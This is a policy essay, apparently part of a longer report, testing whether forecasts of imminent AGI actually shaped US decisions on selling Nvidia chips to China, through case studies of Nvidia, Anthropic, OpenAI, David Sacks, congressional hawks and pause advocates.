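Trump announced the H200 sales about two weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. If officials had been basing chip policy on the progress of coding agents, they should have become more reluctant to sell. They may not have been following that progress, or they may not have thought it had much to do with chips.

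Progress in AI coding agents could support either side's view. In January 2026 Amodei saw AI that writes code as a step towards AI that builds its own successor. The next month, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cited Anthropic's improvements to its coding agent, Claude Code, and its new tools for legal and financial work as evidence that future progress would come from useful applications. Both descriptions were accurate, because a program that writes code can be a successful product and also speed up AI research.

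### Claude Mythos

After the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used the model to argue for the chip controls it already supported. It called the model a "wake-up call" and reported that the makers of the Firefox browser had used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Anthropic thought 2026 might be America's "breakaway opportunity".

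Anthropic's leaders have concluded from both a Chinese success and an American one that denying China chips is urgent. They took R1 as evidence that China was close, and Mythos as evidence that America was ahead and that its lead was valuable. These views are consistent, since protecting a technology matters more the more dangerous it is, whichever country has it. But it's hard to name a new model that would have made Anthropic less keen on chip controls. The best candidate might be a Chinese frontier model developed without American chips.

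Alvin Wang Graylin, a senior fellow at the Asia Society, thinks China is getting close to that. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he said a Chinese food-delivery company had just trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Huawei chips. He said the model was a few months behind the best American models available to the public, and thought it changed the argument for denying China chips.

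This may matter more to chip policy than any of the news about AGI. In August 2025, Mowshowitz could still argue that DeepSeek's next model was late because Beijing had made the company use Huawei's chips, and they hadn't worked. If several Chinese companies can now train strong models on Huawei chips, American controls may have less time left to work than their supporters thought. But a single model doesn't prove that, because running millions of copies takes far more chips than training it once.

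Graylin doesn't dispute that AI will become very capable, but he rejects the idea that the first country to reach AGI would quickly get superintelligence and dominate everyone else. He argued that even a very intelligent system needs time to run experiments and get information from the world. He also thought the United States was spending more than a trillion dollars a year to stay 2% or 3% ahead on benchmarks, while China spent $50 billion to $80 billion. But a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability, especially when most models already score near the top. Mythos, for example, had an ability that matters a great deal to security but that an average of test scores might barely reflect.

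Mythos didn't change Huang's mind about selling to China either, as his answers to Dwarkesh Patel that April showed.

The government responded to more capable models mostly by paying more attention to how American companies release them. According to Graylin, Trump issued a supposedly voluntary executive order on AI, and within days the Commerce Department told Anthropic to take a model offline. Meanwhile, officials kept approving H200 chip sales to China case by case. They understandably treated the two issues separately, since a model that finds flaws in American software is dangerous as soon as criminals can use it, while chips sold to China take a year or more to affect Chinese models.

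### The autumn of 2026

By autumn the evidence of fast progress was much stronger. It included METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic and a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown but still supported chip controls. Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Sacks wanted companies to be liable for harm their products cause, but opposed requiring them to get government approval first.

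This probably doesn't mean Sacks changed his position, although a year earlier he had praised the fierce competition between American companies. He can tell a company to act on its own fears without sharing them, and in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) he said of the worry about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

The proofs and METR's report probably did not prompt the remote-access rule that BIS announced that November. METR published on 5 November, only ten days before the announcement, and officials had almost certainly written most of the rule by then. They could have been reacting to Mythos or to other signs of progress earlier in the year. In Congress, the bills to restrict chip sales gained support after Huang resigned over reports about his personal conduct, which had nothing to do with AGI.

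### Did the plateau claim survive?

The clearest case of a policy that depended on a forecast is in the Brookings commentary of February 2026. According to the commentary, AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", with no dramatic breakthroughs.

Later results made the claim out of date within the year. In March 2026 the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result verified by ARC Prize, which runs the test. That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, but Astra also scored 70.3% with the standard one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a dramatic breakthrough by any reasonable definition.

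A narrow version of the claim is still defensible, since some of the gains may have come from better training methods or from letting models work longer on each problem, rather than from making the models larger. But that wouldn't support the policy argument, which depended on whether superintelligence was near. If other methods lead to superintelligence and also take a lot of computing power, China's access to chips matters just as much.

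These results also don't show that AGI has arrived or will arrive soon. Mathematical proofs and games have clear measures of success, which much of people's work lacks. Sceptics can still reasonably expect AI to take many years to master work without such measures, but they can no longer cite a plateau in AI progress as the reason.

Brookings' main reason for loosening the controls no longer holds. Its evidence that China can catch up without American chips still supports loosening them, and the food-delivery company's model adds to that evidence. Someone could drop the claim about a plateau and still defend the H200 sales, but they would have to argue that the controls don't work rather than that there is no longer much to control.

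Sacks's position is harder to test because he never said that his support for exports depended on slow progress. His remarks in June and September 2026 were about regulation and don't suggest that he has changed his mind about exports. Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI now looks premature, but he too had supported exports before GPT-5.

It would be easier to tell whether people follow the evidence if they said in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials choose such triggers. Officials could, for example, promise to reconsider their assumptions once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or once it automates more than half of AI research. Neither Sacks's post nor the Brookings commentary named a trigger. Supporters of denial could likewise say how many chips Huawei would have to make before they would give up on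 the controls.

The clearest change of mind about chips in this period was David Manheim's. He was persuaded by Erich Grunewald's argument, not by the release of a new AI model.

The table shows what changed around each episode. A change in the last column didn't necessarily happen because of the episode.

| Episode | Timeline claims | Chip and export policy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | No change found; Amodei kept 2026 or 2027 | H20 sales stopped in April, perhaps partly because of R1, and allowed again that summer |
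| GPT-5, August 2025 | Sacks and Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI; Clark kept his dates | No change found; the turn to exports came earlier |
| Longer forecasts, autumn 2025 | Kokotajlo moved to around 2030; Karpathy said about a decade | No change found that followed from the forecasts |
| Coding agents, late 2025 | Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away; Brookings saw a plateau | H200 sales approved in December; no link to the agents found |
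| Claude Mythos, spring 2026 | Anthropic expected transformative AI by 2028 and saw progress accelerating; no change found among officials | No change found in H200 policy; more government attention to model releases |
| Proofs and faster research, autumn 2026 | Amodei saw drastically faster progress; no new AGI dates found from officials | Remote access restricted and chip bills advanced; no link to the proofs found |

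## Are the timeline claims sincere, or do they serve commercial interests?

If news about AI rarely changed anyone's position on chip exports, those positions may never have depended on AGI forecasts. Nvidia sells chips and wants to export them, while Anthropic competes with Chinese model developers and wants to deny them chips. A cynic could predict both positions from the companies' commercial interests, without knowing what either chief executive thinks about AGI.

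But a belief can be both sincere and profitable. People who expected AGI soon had a reason to found AI companies, and those companies now do better if customers and governments expect it too. Other people may honestly come to believe whatever suits their business. Nobody can observe a belief directly, but three tests give some evidence of whether it depends on an interest:

- The timing test: did the speaker make the claim before having an interest in it? If so, the interest didn't create the claim, though it may help to keep it alive.
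- The cost test: does the speaker lose money, allies or influence by making the claim? People seldom pay to say what they don't believe, although they may pay for a good reputation.
- The change test: does the claim stay the same when the interest changes? If the two change together, the interest is a likely cause, unless the evidence changed at the same time.

A person's AGI forecast can pass a test that their position on chips fails, so the two need separate treatment.

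### Nvidia

Nvidia reported $17.1 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, for the financial year that ended in January 2025, about 13% of its total. When the administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, and it expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. The halt lasted about three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

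Nvidia lobbied hard to regain the Chinese market. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H200 decision came after months of lobbying by Huang, who had become close to Trump. Licensing records released in November 2026 show that, under that decision, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent alone could buy 150,000, twice the per-company figure in earlier reports, although none of the approved chips had shipped by that date. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 both chipmakers were asking the administration to remove or weaken the chip measures in the defence bill.

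Lobbying may explain less of this than it appears to. Ray Wang, a chip analyst quoted by Fortune (2025), pointed out that the administration first signalled it would license the H20 as part of a trade truce with Beijing. Trump may have wanted leverage in the trade talks as much as he wanted to please Huang.

Huang's position on exports fails the timing test, since Nvidia was selling to China long before he argued that such sales help America win. It also does poorly on the cost test, because it would earn Nvidia money if Washington and Beijing both accepted it. His public claim that Huawei's chips are good enough to train strong models is harder to explain as salesmanship, since most companies don't say that about a competitor.

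Huang kept arguing for exports to China even as Nvidia's sales there fell almost to nothing and its sales elsewhere grew enormously. That is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears, because Nvidia still had a large interest in a market it could regain. In May 2025, Huang valued that market at about $50 billion a year.

#### What Huang says about AGI

In November 2023 Huang said AI could be fairly competitive with people within five years, and in March 2024 he gave the same period for AI to pass any test people set for it. If he had chosen his AGI forecast to support exports, one might expect him to put AGI decades away instead. He was careful about the definition both times, and he thought it much harder to say when AI would match human intelligence more broadly, because scientists don't agree on how minds work.

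In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang how long it would take to build an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," he said. "I think we've achieved AGI." He then weakened the claim considerably, saying that the company wouldn't have to last and putting the odds that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero. On this definition, an AI that launched one briefly popular app might count as AGI, which is far less than Amodei's country of geniuses would have to do.

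Under the hypothesis, someone who expects AGI soon (or thinks it has arrived) should be reluctant to sell chips to China. Huang's forecasts therefore don't fit the hypothesis, but they fit Nvidia's interests fairly well. Customers buy more chips if they think AI is already very capable, and officials grant more export licences if they think it isn't a weapon. If AGI has arrived and the world looks much as it did before, then AGI can't be worth keeping from China.

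This doesn't show that Huang is insincere, since Fridman supplied the definition and Huang may simply have answered the question. But anyone who wants to use his remark as evidence about AGI should first ask whether they would call the AI that founded that hypothetical company AGI.

### Anthropic

Anthropic gains from chip denial because Chinese companies with fewer chips make weaker models or serve fewer customers, and so take less business from it. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American AI companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

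Anthropic also needs chips, which are scarce. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group, told Congress that Chinese buyers compete with American ones for the same hardware. It cited reports that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion of Nvidia's best chips into China in three months. ARI was defending the Gain AI Act, which would have required exporters to certify that foreign sales wouldn't create a backlog for American customers. That requirement would have benefited any large American chip buyer, whatever it thought about AGI.

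Amodei's expectation that AI would become very powerful predates Anthropic, which he and several OpenAI colleagues founded in 2021. At Google in 2016, he co-wrote a paper on preventing accidents with more capable AI systems. At OpenAI in 2018, he and Danny Hernandez showed that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every few months, and argued that people should prepare for systems far beyond those of the day. He also co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws. This timing is reasonably good evidence that his forecast is sincere. OpenAI also needed to look important to its donors and investors, but he had much less money at stake then.

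His position on chips doesn't pass as clearly. When he urged a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to finished models, he was running a company that stood to gain. The argument could still have followed from his belief, held since 2018, that computing power drives AI, because that belief raises the question of who should have the computing power.

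The best evidence on what Anthropic's position has cost it dates from September 2025, when it stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese groups, wherever those companies were registered. Anthropic had never offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad had been able to use it. Amodei later said the company had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. At the time of the cutoff, Anthropic's revenue was running at a little over $5 billion a year. If he meant annual revenue, the company gave up perhaps 5% to 10% of it, a significant loss that it could afford.

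The figure comes from Anthropic alone, and the ban also benefited the company by making it harder for Chinese competitors to open accounts and distil Claude. It made Anthropic's calls for chip controls more credible too, since critics could otherwise have asked why the company wanted to deny China chips while selling it the models that run on them.

Anthropic left a major technology trade group in September 2026 because the group was trying to soften the chip bills, according to *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026). Such groups usually help companies with many issues, from taxes to data centres, and a company that leaves over one issue loses that help.

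Nvidia provided something like a change test in November 2025, when it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic agreed to use large amounts of Nvidia's hardware. The prospect of Nvidia's money did not stop Amodei from comparing the H200 sales to arming North Korea two months later. But Anthropic's main interest, in having weaker Chinese competitors, never changed, and nobody has yet offered it a reason to want chip sales. If Beijing invited Anthropic to sell Claude in China and the company still wanted to withhold chips, that would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

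#### What Nvidia accuses Anthropic of

In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American companies should innovate rather than tell "tall tales". In June Huang said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic answered that Amodei had never claimed that. In January 2026 Huang called executives who ask for more regulation "deeply conflicted", saying they were running companies and speaking for themselves.

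The last part is true, and it applies to Huang as well. But it's a weak objection to the chip controls in particular, because many people with nothing to gain from Anthropic's sales also support them, including McGuire, who defended them in government before doing so at a think tank. Anthropic's support for rules that would bind it too is some evidence against the idea that it wants a monopoly, but a large company can often afford to follow rules that a small one can't.

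### OpenAI

OpenAI comes closest to a natural experiment, in which one factor changes while the others stay roughly the same. It began with the same interests as Anthropic, but then became much closer to Nvidia, and its position on chips softened.

In March 2025, Lehane (2025), who runs OpenAI's policy work, told the White House that America's AI industry was approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake it by 2030. Lehane wanted to keep the structure of Biden's diffusion rule, with China in a bottom tier of countries that couldn't get American AI systems, and to coordinate global bans on Huawei's chips. He also wanted America to be "winning diffusion", and counted the whole world except China and its few allies as the market. OpenAI gave up nothing by excluding China, since it didn't offer its products there.

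Google's business more visibly shaped its answer to the same consultation. The company rents out computing power around the world, and Just Security reports that Google asked for new export rules to avoid "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers".

OpenAI's position changed gradually. The table sets it beside the company's other circumstances.

| Date | What changed around OpenAI | Its position on chips for China | What it said about AI progress |
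|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | It was already a large user of Nvidia chips | Supported "strict export controls" | America's industry was approaching AGI |
| September–October 2025 | Nvidia agreed to a deal worth up to $100 billion | Asked the White House to loosen some export rules, for AI safety testing | Altman aimed for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| February–June 2026 | Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment | One line asking to "strengthen export controls", without naming China | Models were improving "on a timescale of months" |
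| August–October 2026 | Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre | Silent, according to congressional aides and lobbyists | Asked Congress for mandatory safety rules |
| November 2026 | Democrats won both houses of Congress; Huang resigned, then returned | Backed the push in Congress for tighter limits | Called for limits on how smart AI may become |

CSET's *Worth Knowing* described a 2025 deal that would make Nvidia a major investor in OpenAI. Politico made most of the rest of the story public, reporting on 20 October 2026 that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits. Stan's summary of that report quotes a congressional aide who said OpenAI had once been "with us on this" but that its position was now fuzzy. "Silence is doing Nvidia's work for it," the aide said. Supporters of the chip bills had been counting on OpenAI's help that autumn.

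The obvious explanation for OpenAI's silence is Nvidia's money. Nvidia's stake in OpenAI doesn't give OpenAI a share of Nvidia's sales in China, so OpenAI wouldn't profit directly if those sales grew, but it does need Nvidia's goodwill. The August agreement made Nvidia the only chip supplier at an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease, and the guarantee for the first phase presumably makes the project easier to finance. OpenAI might therefore avoid an argument with Nvidia even if nobody asked it to.

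Another explanation, which a lobbyist gave Politico, is that nobody at OpenAI wanted to challenge the president. "They got the message," the lobbyist said. Trump had approved the H200 sales himself, so campaigning against them meant opposing him, and he could hurt OpenAI in many ways unrelated to chips.

Both explanations fit the evidence up to October, but the events of November favour the second. On 13 November, *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI supported the effort in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips. Nvidia still owned its stake and had not withdrawn its guarantee, but the politics had changed. Democrats had just won both houses, Huang had resigned the day before, and members of both parties were competing to look tough on chip sales.

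The evidence isn't conclusive, because Nvidia was in turmoil that week and poorly placed to punish a customer. But Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Huang, so OpenAI was still taking some risk.

OpenAI may also have faced pressure from its own staff. The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy* reports that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, posted a news story about OpenAI's changing stance in an internal channel and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?" If he had to ask, the change probably didn't come from the people who forecast AI progress.

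#### Did its forecasts change too?

OpenAI's other statements became more urgent, which would be surprising if it had gone quiet because it no longer expected AGI soon. In a May 2026 letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026) called computing power the most critical resource for a nation that wants to determine its own future. He wrote that models were improving within months, while new data centres took much longer.

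Those are two of the main premises of Amodei's argument for denying China chips. Lehane drew a different conclusion from them and didn't mention export controls. He asked the government to secure a reserve of "strategic compute", like its oil reserve, so it could run the best models when it needed them. OpenAI sells such models, and it could keep its claims about the speed of AI and use them to support a request that offended neither Nvidia nor the president.

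In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reports and checks before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). At the end of November its leaders advocated "evolving limits" on how smart AI can become relative to people (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI leaders urge guardrails so humans 'remain in control'*). Proposing such limits would be odd if they expected AI to stay well below human ability for decades.

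So OpenAI's position on chips fails the change test, but its forecast passes, at least as far as Nvidia is concerned. The cost test gives a similar result. OpenAI supported strict controls when it had little to lose, stopped when supporting them became risky, and started again once many others supported them too.

One company's chip policy changed twice in about a year while its AGI timeline barely moved, which is also evidence against the hypothesis. Anthropic also took Nvidia's money and faced a president who wanted the sales, but it kept speaking out. Stronger conviction could explain the difference. So could Anthropic having less to lose, because it runs many of its models on Google's and Amazon's chips and had already fallen out with the administration over other issues.

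But the experiment can't show whether OpenAI's forecasts are sincere. The company has needed investors throughout, and investors like to hear that AGI is near, so we can't see what OpenAI would say about AGI without that incentive.

### David Sacks

Sacks was a technology investor before he became AI czar and remained one afterward. According to Transformer, his investments included Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. The New York Times examined his financial disclosures in November 2025 and counted 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with AI ties, which his policies might help.

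Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House can waive the rule. It gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The waivers stated that he had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets, and that what remained was not large enough to be likely to affect his work. The Times objected that his public filings didn't give the value of his remaining stakes or say when he had sold the others.

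Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said the newspaper had strung together anecdotes that didn't support its headline. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules for part-time officials, that government ethics lawyers had told him which kinds of AI company to sell, and that his public service had cost him money.

It's hard to say which chip policy would make Sacks richer. Most of the companies in a portfolio like his use AI models and computing power rather than sell them. They gain from light regulation and cheap models, so his opposition to AI rules suits them. Chip sales to China do less for them and might raise the price of computing power at home. In September 2025, Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported that he was urging Senate Republicans to drop the bill, which would have given American buyers priority for chips. Start-ups like those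 he invests in were among the buyers the bill was meant to help.

His "Goldilocks" view of AI fails the timing test because he had invested in technology companies for years before he wrote the post. If he sold stakes at a loss or missed later gains, that was a result of holding office, not of doubting that AGI is near. The president he worked for and many of his friends in the industry agreed with his policy, so he seems to have given up nothing by expressing that doubt.

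The change test is a little more favourable to him. After he left the post in 2026, he no longer had to defend the administration's decisions, but he kept dismissing the alarm about AI and opposing rules that require government approval. That suggests he had not just been repeating the administration's position. However, he is still an investor, and those views still suit his investments.

### Is AGI itself a sales pitch?

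Some critics think the talk of AGI exists mainly to raise money. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer retells, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI to compete with it. An official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Eight years later, OpenAI's submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to the Chinese threat. For example, OpenAI cited beating China as a reason to give it relief from state laws and the right to train its models on copyrighted material. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that people can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

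Much of this evidence is about the race with China and has little to do with AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could let Chinese companies pull ahead. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has no sympathy for fears about superintelligence, funded a campaign that used the same argument against a California bill to require safety tests. People with every kind of timeline have used the race argument. So if AGI talk is a sales device, the companies hardly needed it to get favours from Washington. It would have been more useful with investors, who want to hear about enormous profits.

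Leopold Aschenbrenner published his forecast of AGI by 2027 before he started an investment fund, which came to manage more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chip and data-centre companies. That order suggests the forecast was sincere. He also stands to lose money if he is wrong, unlike a forecaster who only collects speaking fees. His critics, however, take the fund as evidence that he wrote the essay for commercial gain, and it does give him a reason not to change his mind in public.

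Warnings of disaster invite regulation, which makes them a risky way to sell a product. Critics can answer that the warnings also advertise how powerful the product is, and that large companies may welcome rules that keep out small ones. But if both playing down the danger and playing it up are treated as sales tactics, nothing a company says could count as sincere. A more useful test is whether a company supports measures that would hurt its own business. OpenAI's request for mandatory checks before release would delay its own products. If Congress passes such a law and OpenAI then works to weaken it, the critics will have better evidence.

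The critics have interests too. Transformer, which says CSET and RAND were among the organisations that shaped Biden's chip policy, discloses that its main funder also funded both and has close links with Anthropic. If claims that go against the speaker's interests are more credible, this makes the article more credible, because its author was criticising her own funder's allies.

### Why motive doesn't settle the question

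Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate the smuggling, as Nvidia said, but it was right that there was a great deal of it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is roughly a million chips, if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Huang, who had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, conceded at the Senate hearing that smuggling was happening. Nvidia had a motive too, so comparing the two companies' motives would not have shown which one was right about the smuggling.

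Wilkins (2026) raises a broader suspicion in *Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?*, arguing that the alarm about chip sales helps the United States protect an economic order in which it comes first. Even if he is right, China's army might still get better weapons from American chips, and the chips might still matter if AGI arrives in 2029.

Motive matters when outsiders can't check a claim. They can check how many chips Nvidia sold or whether a model solves a problem, but not what Anthropic has redacted from METR's report or what OpenAI's unreleased models can do. Both companies gain if people believe that progress is fast, so it's reasonable to give their claims about these things less weight until someone independent has seen the evidence. The same applies to Huang's statement that Huawei has shipped "millions" of chips.

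Agreement among AI companies that AGI is near should also count for less than it seems to, because they share an interest in saying so. Remarks that hurt the speaker's own case are stronger evidence. Chhabra admits that China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, and Huang admits that extra chips would give Chinese companies more computing power. An official who accepted both points would still have to work out how long China will take to build that industry and how much the extra computing power matters, and neither answer depends on the speakers' commercial interests.

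## Which factions do not fit the pattern?

The hypothesis predicts that some people expect AGI soon and would deny China chips, while others doubt it and would sell them. Both groups are easy to find. Anthropic's Jack Clark told the House Select Committee on China in June 2025 that companies might be able to build powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and he wanted the United States to control the flow of compute to China (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Two months later Aaron Ginn, whose company manages AI data centres, said on the technology show TBPN that many China hawks were really "AGI zealots", and he defended Nvidia's sales to China.

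Other people combine these views differently. John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee, called for "airtight export controls" at the same hearing, and his opening statement didn't mention AGI. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, testified that export controls were extremely important but that it was difficult or impossible to predict how AI would develop. Replying to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, wanted to delay AGI and thought selling American chips abroad might help.

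| | Would deny China chips | Would sell China chips |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks AGI could come soon | Jack Clark, June 2025: powerful AI possible by early 2027. Dario Amodei, January 2026: H200 sales are "crazy" | Thane Ruthenis, May 2025: sales might delay AGI. Jensen Huang, March 2026: AGI is here, on a loose definition |
| Doubts it, or argues without it | John Moolenaar, June 2025: a new Cold War. Thomas Mahnken, June 2025: a long competition. Chris McGuire, 2026: controls pay off with or without AGI | David Sacks, August 2025: AGI is overhyped. Aaron Ginn, August 2025: AI is "computing that talks like a human". Brookings, February 2026: superintelligence may not be imminent |

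Few politicians say when they expect AGI, so the bottom row mixes people who doubt that it's near with people who leave timing out of their argument. The top right cell has the weakest examples, because Ruthenis gave no date and Huang's definition is easy for an AI to meet.

### Hawks who argue without AGI

Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, told the hearing that AI would shape the economy, diplomacy and the armed forces "for decades to come". When the administration let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025, he said controls should keep China's military "from leapfrogging ahead with U.S. hardware" (Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025)). In January 2026 he wrote to the Commerce Department that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support with a model that later appeared in Chinese army systems (the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar*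 (2026)). None of this depends on AGI, because a model that helps an army today would still help it if AGI were 50 years away.

Moolenaar would allow some chip sales to China. In August 2025 he proposed letting it buy chips slightly better than the best it could mass-produce, while limiting its total AI compute to 10% of America's (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*).

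The cap makes this stricter than it sounds. IFP's estimate of a fivefold American advantage in 2025 would put China at about 20% of US compute, so the United States would have had to double its compute before China could add any. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates a tenfold advantage, which would put China at the 10% limit. Once at the limit, China's compute could grow as fast as America's. A fixed ratio suits someone who expects a long rivalry. Someone who thought the next two years would decide the race would probably want a much larger margin and see little reason to sell China better chips than it could make.

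Senator Jim Banks also argues from rivalry with China. In December 2026, days after Huang testified, he cited a survey to argue that Americans don't want to send the best chips to China, "our biggest adversary" (IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026)). His bill's new name, the SI Overwatch Act, follows Trump's rebranding of AI and isn't evidence of when he expects AGI. Banks said the defence bill also included export-control legislation from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican. Neither senator is known for a view on when AGI will arrive.

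Some hawks use part of the AGI argument without giving a date for AGI. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January 2026 that AI improves other AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". This is Amodei's premise that a lead in AI compounds, which doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. The committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026) also includes a plainer concern with military power.

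Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, was more explicit. At the June hearing, he played a clip from *The Matrix*, warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", and announced a bill to require AGI to follow human values and laws. But on chips, he talked about China's military and its human rights abuses. Politicians who fear AGI may still find it easier to defend chip controls by pointing to harms that people can already see.

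#### Is Pottinger an exception?

Matt Pottinger, who advised Trump on national security in his first term, makes the fullest case against selling H200 chips to China that doesn't rely on AGI. *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (Pottinger, 2026) compares the sales to selling China the technology that keeps American submarines quiet. He told Mast's committee that the chips would help China with nuclear weapons, surveillance, cyberattacks, drones and biological warfare. He also argued that subsidised Chinese companies could use them to win customers from American AI developers and cloud providers.

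His written testimony never mentions AGI, but he doesn't seem to doubt that it's near. A year earlier, he and Amodei had forecast in The Wall Street Journal that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel winners by 2027. He told the committee that "transformational capabilities are beginning to emerge". He may have left out the forecast because he thought including it would persuade fewer members.

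Still, his view of China would probably be enough to make him oppose the H200 sales, though expecting AGI soon may make him more alarmed about them. The administration he served was restricting Chinese technology companies before language models had attracted much attention, and he praises the export controls of that period.

Pottinger and Moolenaar disagree about whether American chips can keep China dependent. Pottinger called the idea that Beijing would let itself become "addicted" to them "pure fantasy". He quoted Wei Shaojun of China's semiconductor industry association, who said the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better" and eventually perhaps to lead. By Pottinger's figures, Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for chipmaking in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014.

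He thought the United States should welcome this spending, and compared it to the way American research on missile defence rattled the Soviet Union in the 1980s. He had no objection to China spending hundreds of billions of dollars to stay in second place if it wanted to. But the comparison leaves out the chip factories China will get for its money, which will go on making chips even if they never catch up with TSMC's.

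He has better evidence that China is short of compute now. Days before he testified, Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and blamed the shortage of compute.

All these hawks argue from the belief that China is an adversary and will use better AI against the United States. That belief alone would justify restricting lorries and steel too, since an army can use them. To single out chips, hawks also need Pottinger's claim that chips are the main thing holding China back. Mahnken cautioned that controls on nuclear technology had worked well because few people had the knowledge and governments could define exactly what to restrict. He expected China to get better at AI despite US controls, so he wanted Washington to adopt AI faster as well.

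### Why do people who want a halt support chip controls?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, whichever country builds it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares decline to predict when that might happen. They still want an international ban, because they think it could happen soon and nobody would get a second chance. They think nobody would win a race to superintelligence, so neither definition of winning fits their view.

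Pause AI, a campaign group, also wants an enforceable international treaty that China would sign. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. His advice concerns who should help build AI, and someone could follow it whatever their view on chip sales.

A ban on building superintelligence needs a way to catch cheats. A company can hide its code, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, which come from a handful of factories and use a great deal of electricity. If governments know where the chips are, they can look for large undeclared clusters. Yudkowsky and Soares would put large collections of chips under international monitoring, and suggest that nobody should have more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 outside that monitoring.

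Astral Codex Ten explains how this leads safety advocates to support some of the hawks' policies. Tags that report a chip's location and use would help monitor a future pause and help stop smuggling now. Safety advocates who want to stop the race can therefore support the Chip Security Act along with hawks who want to win it.

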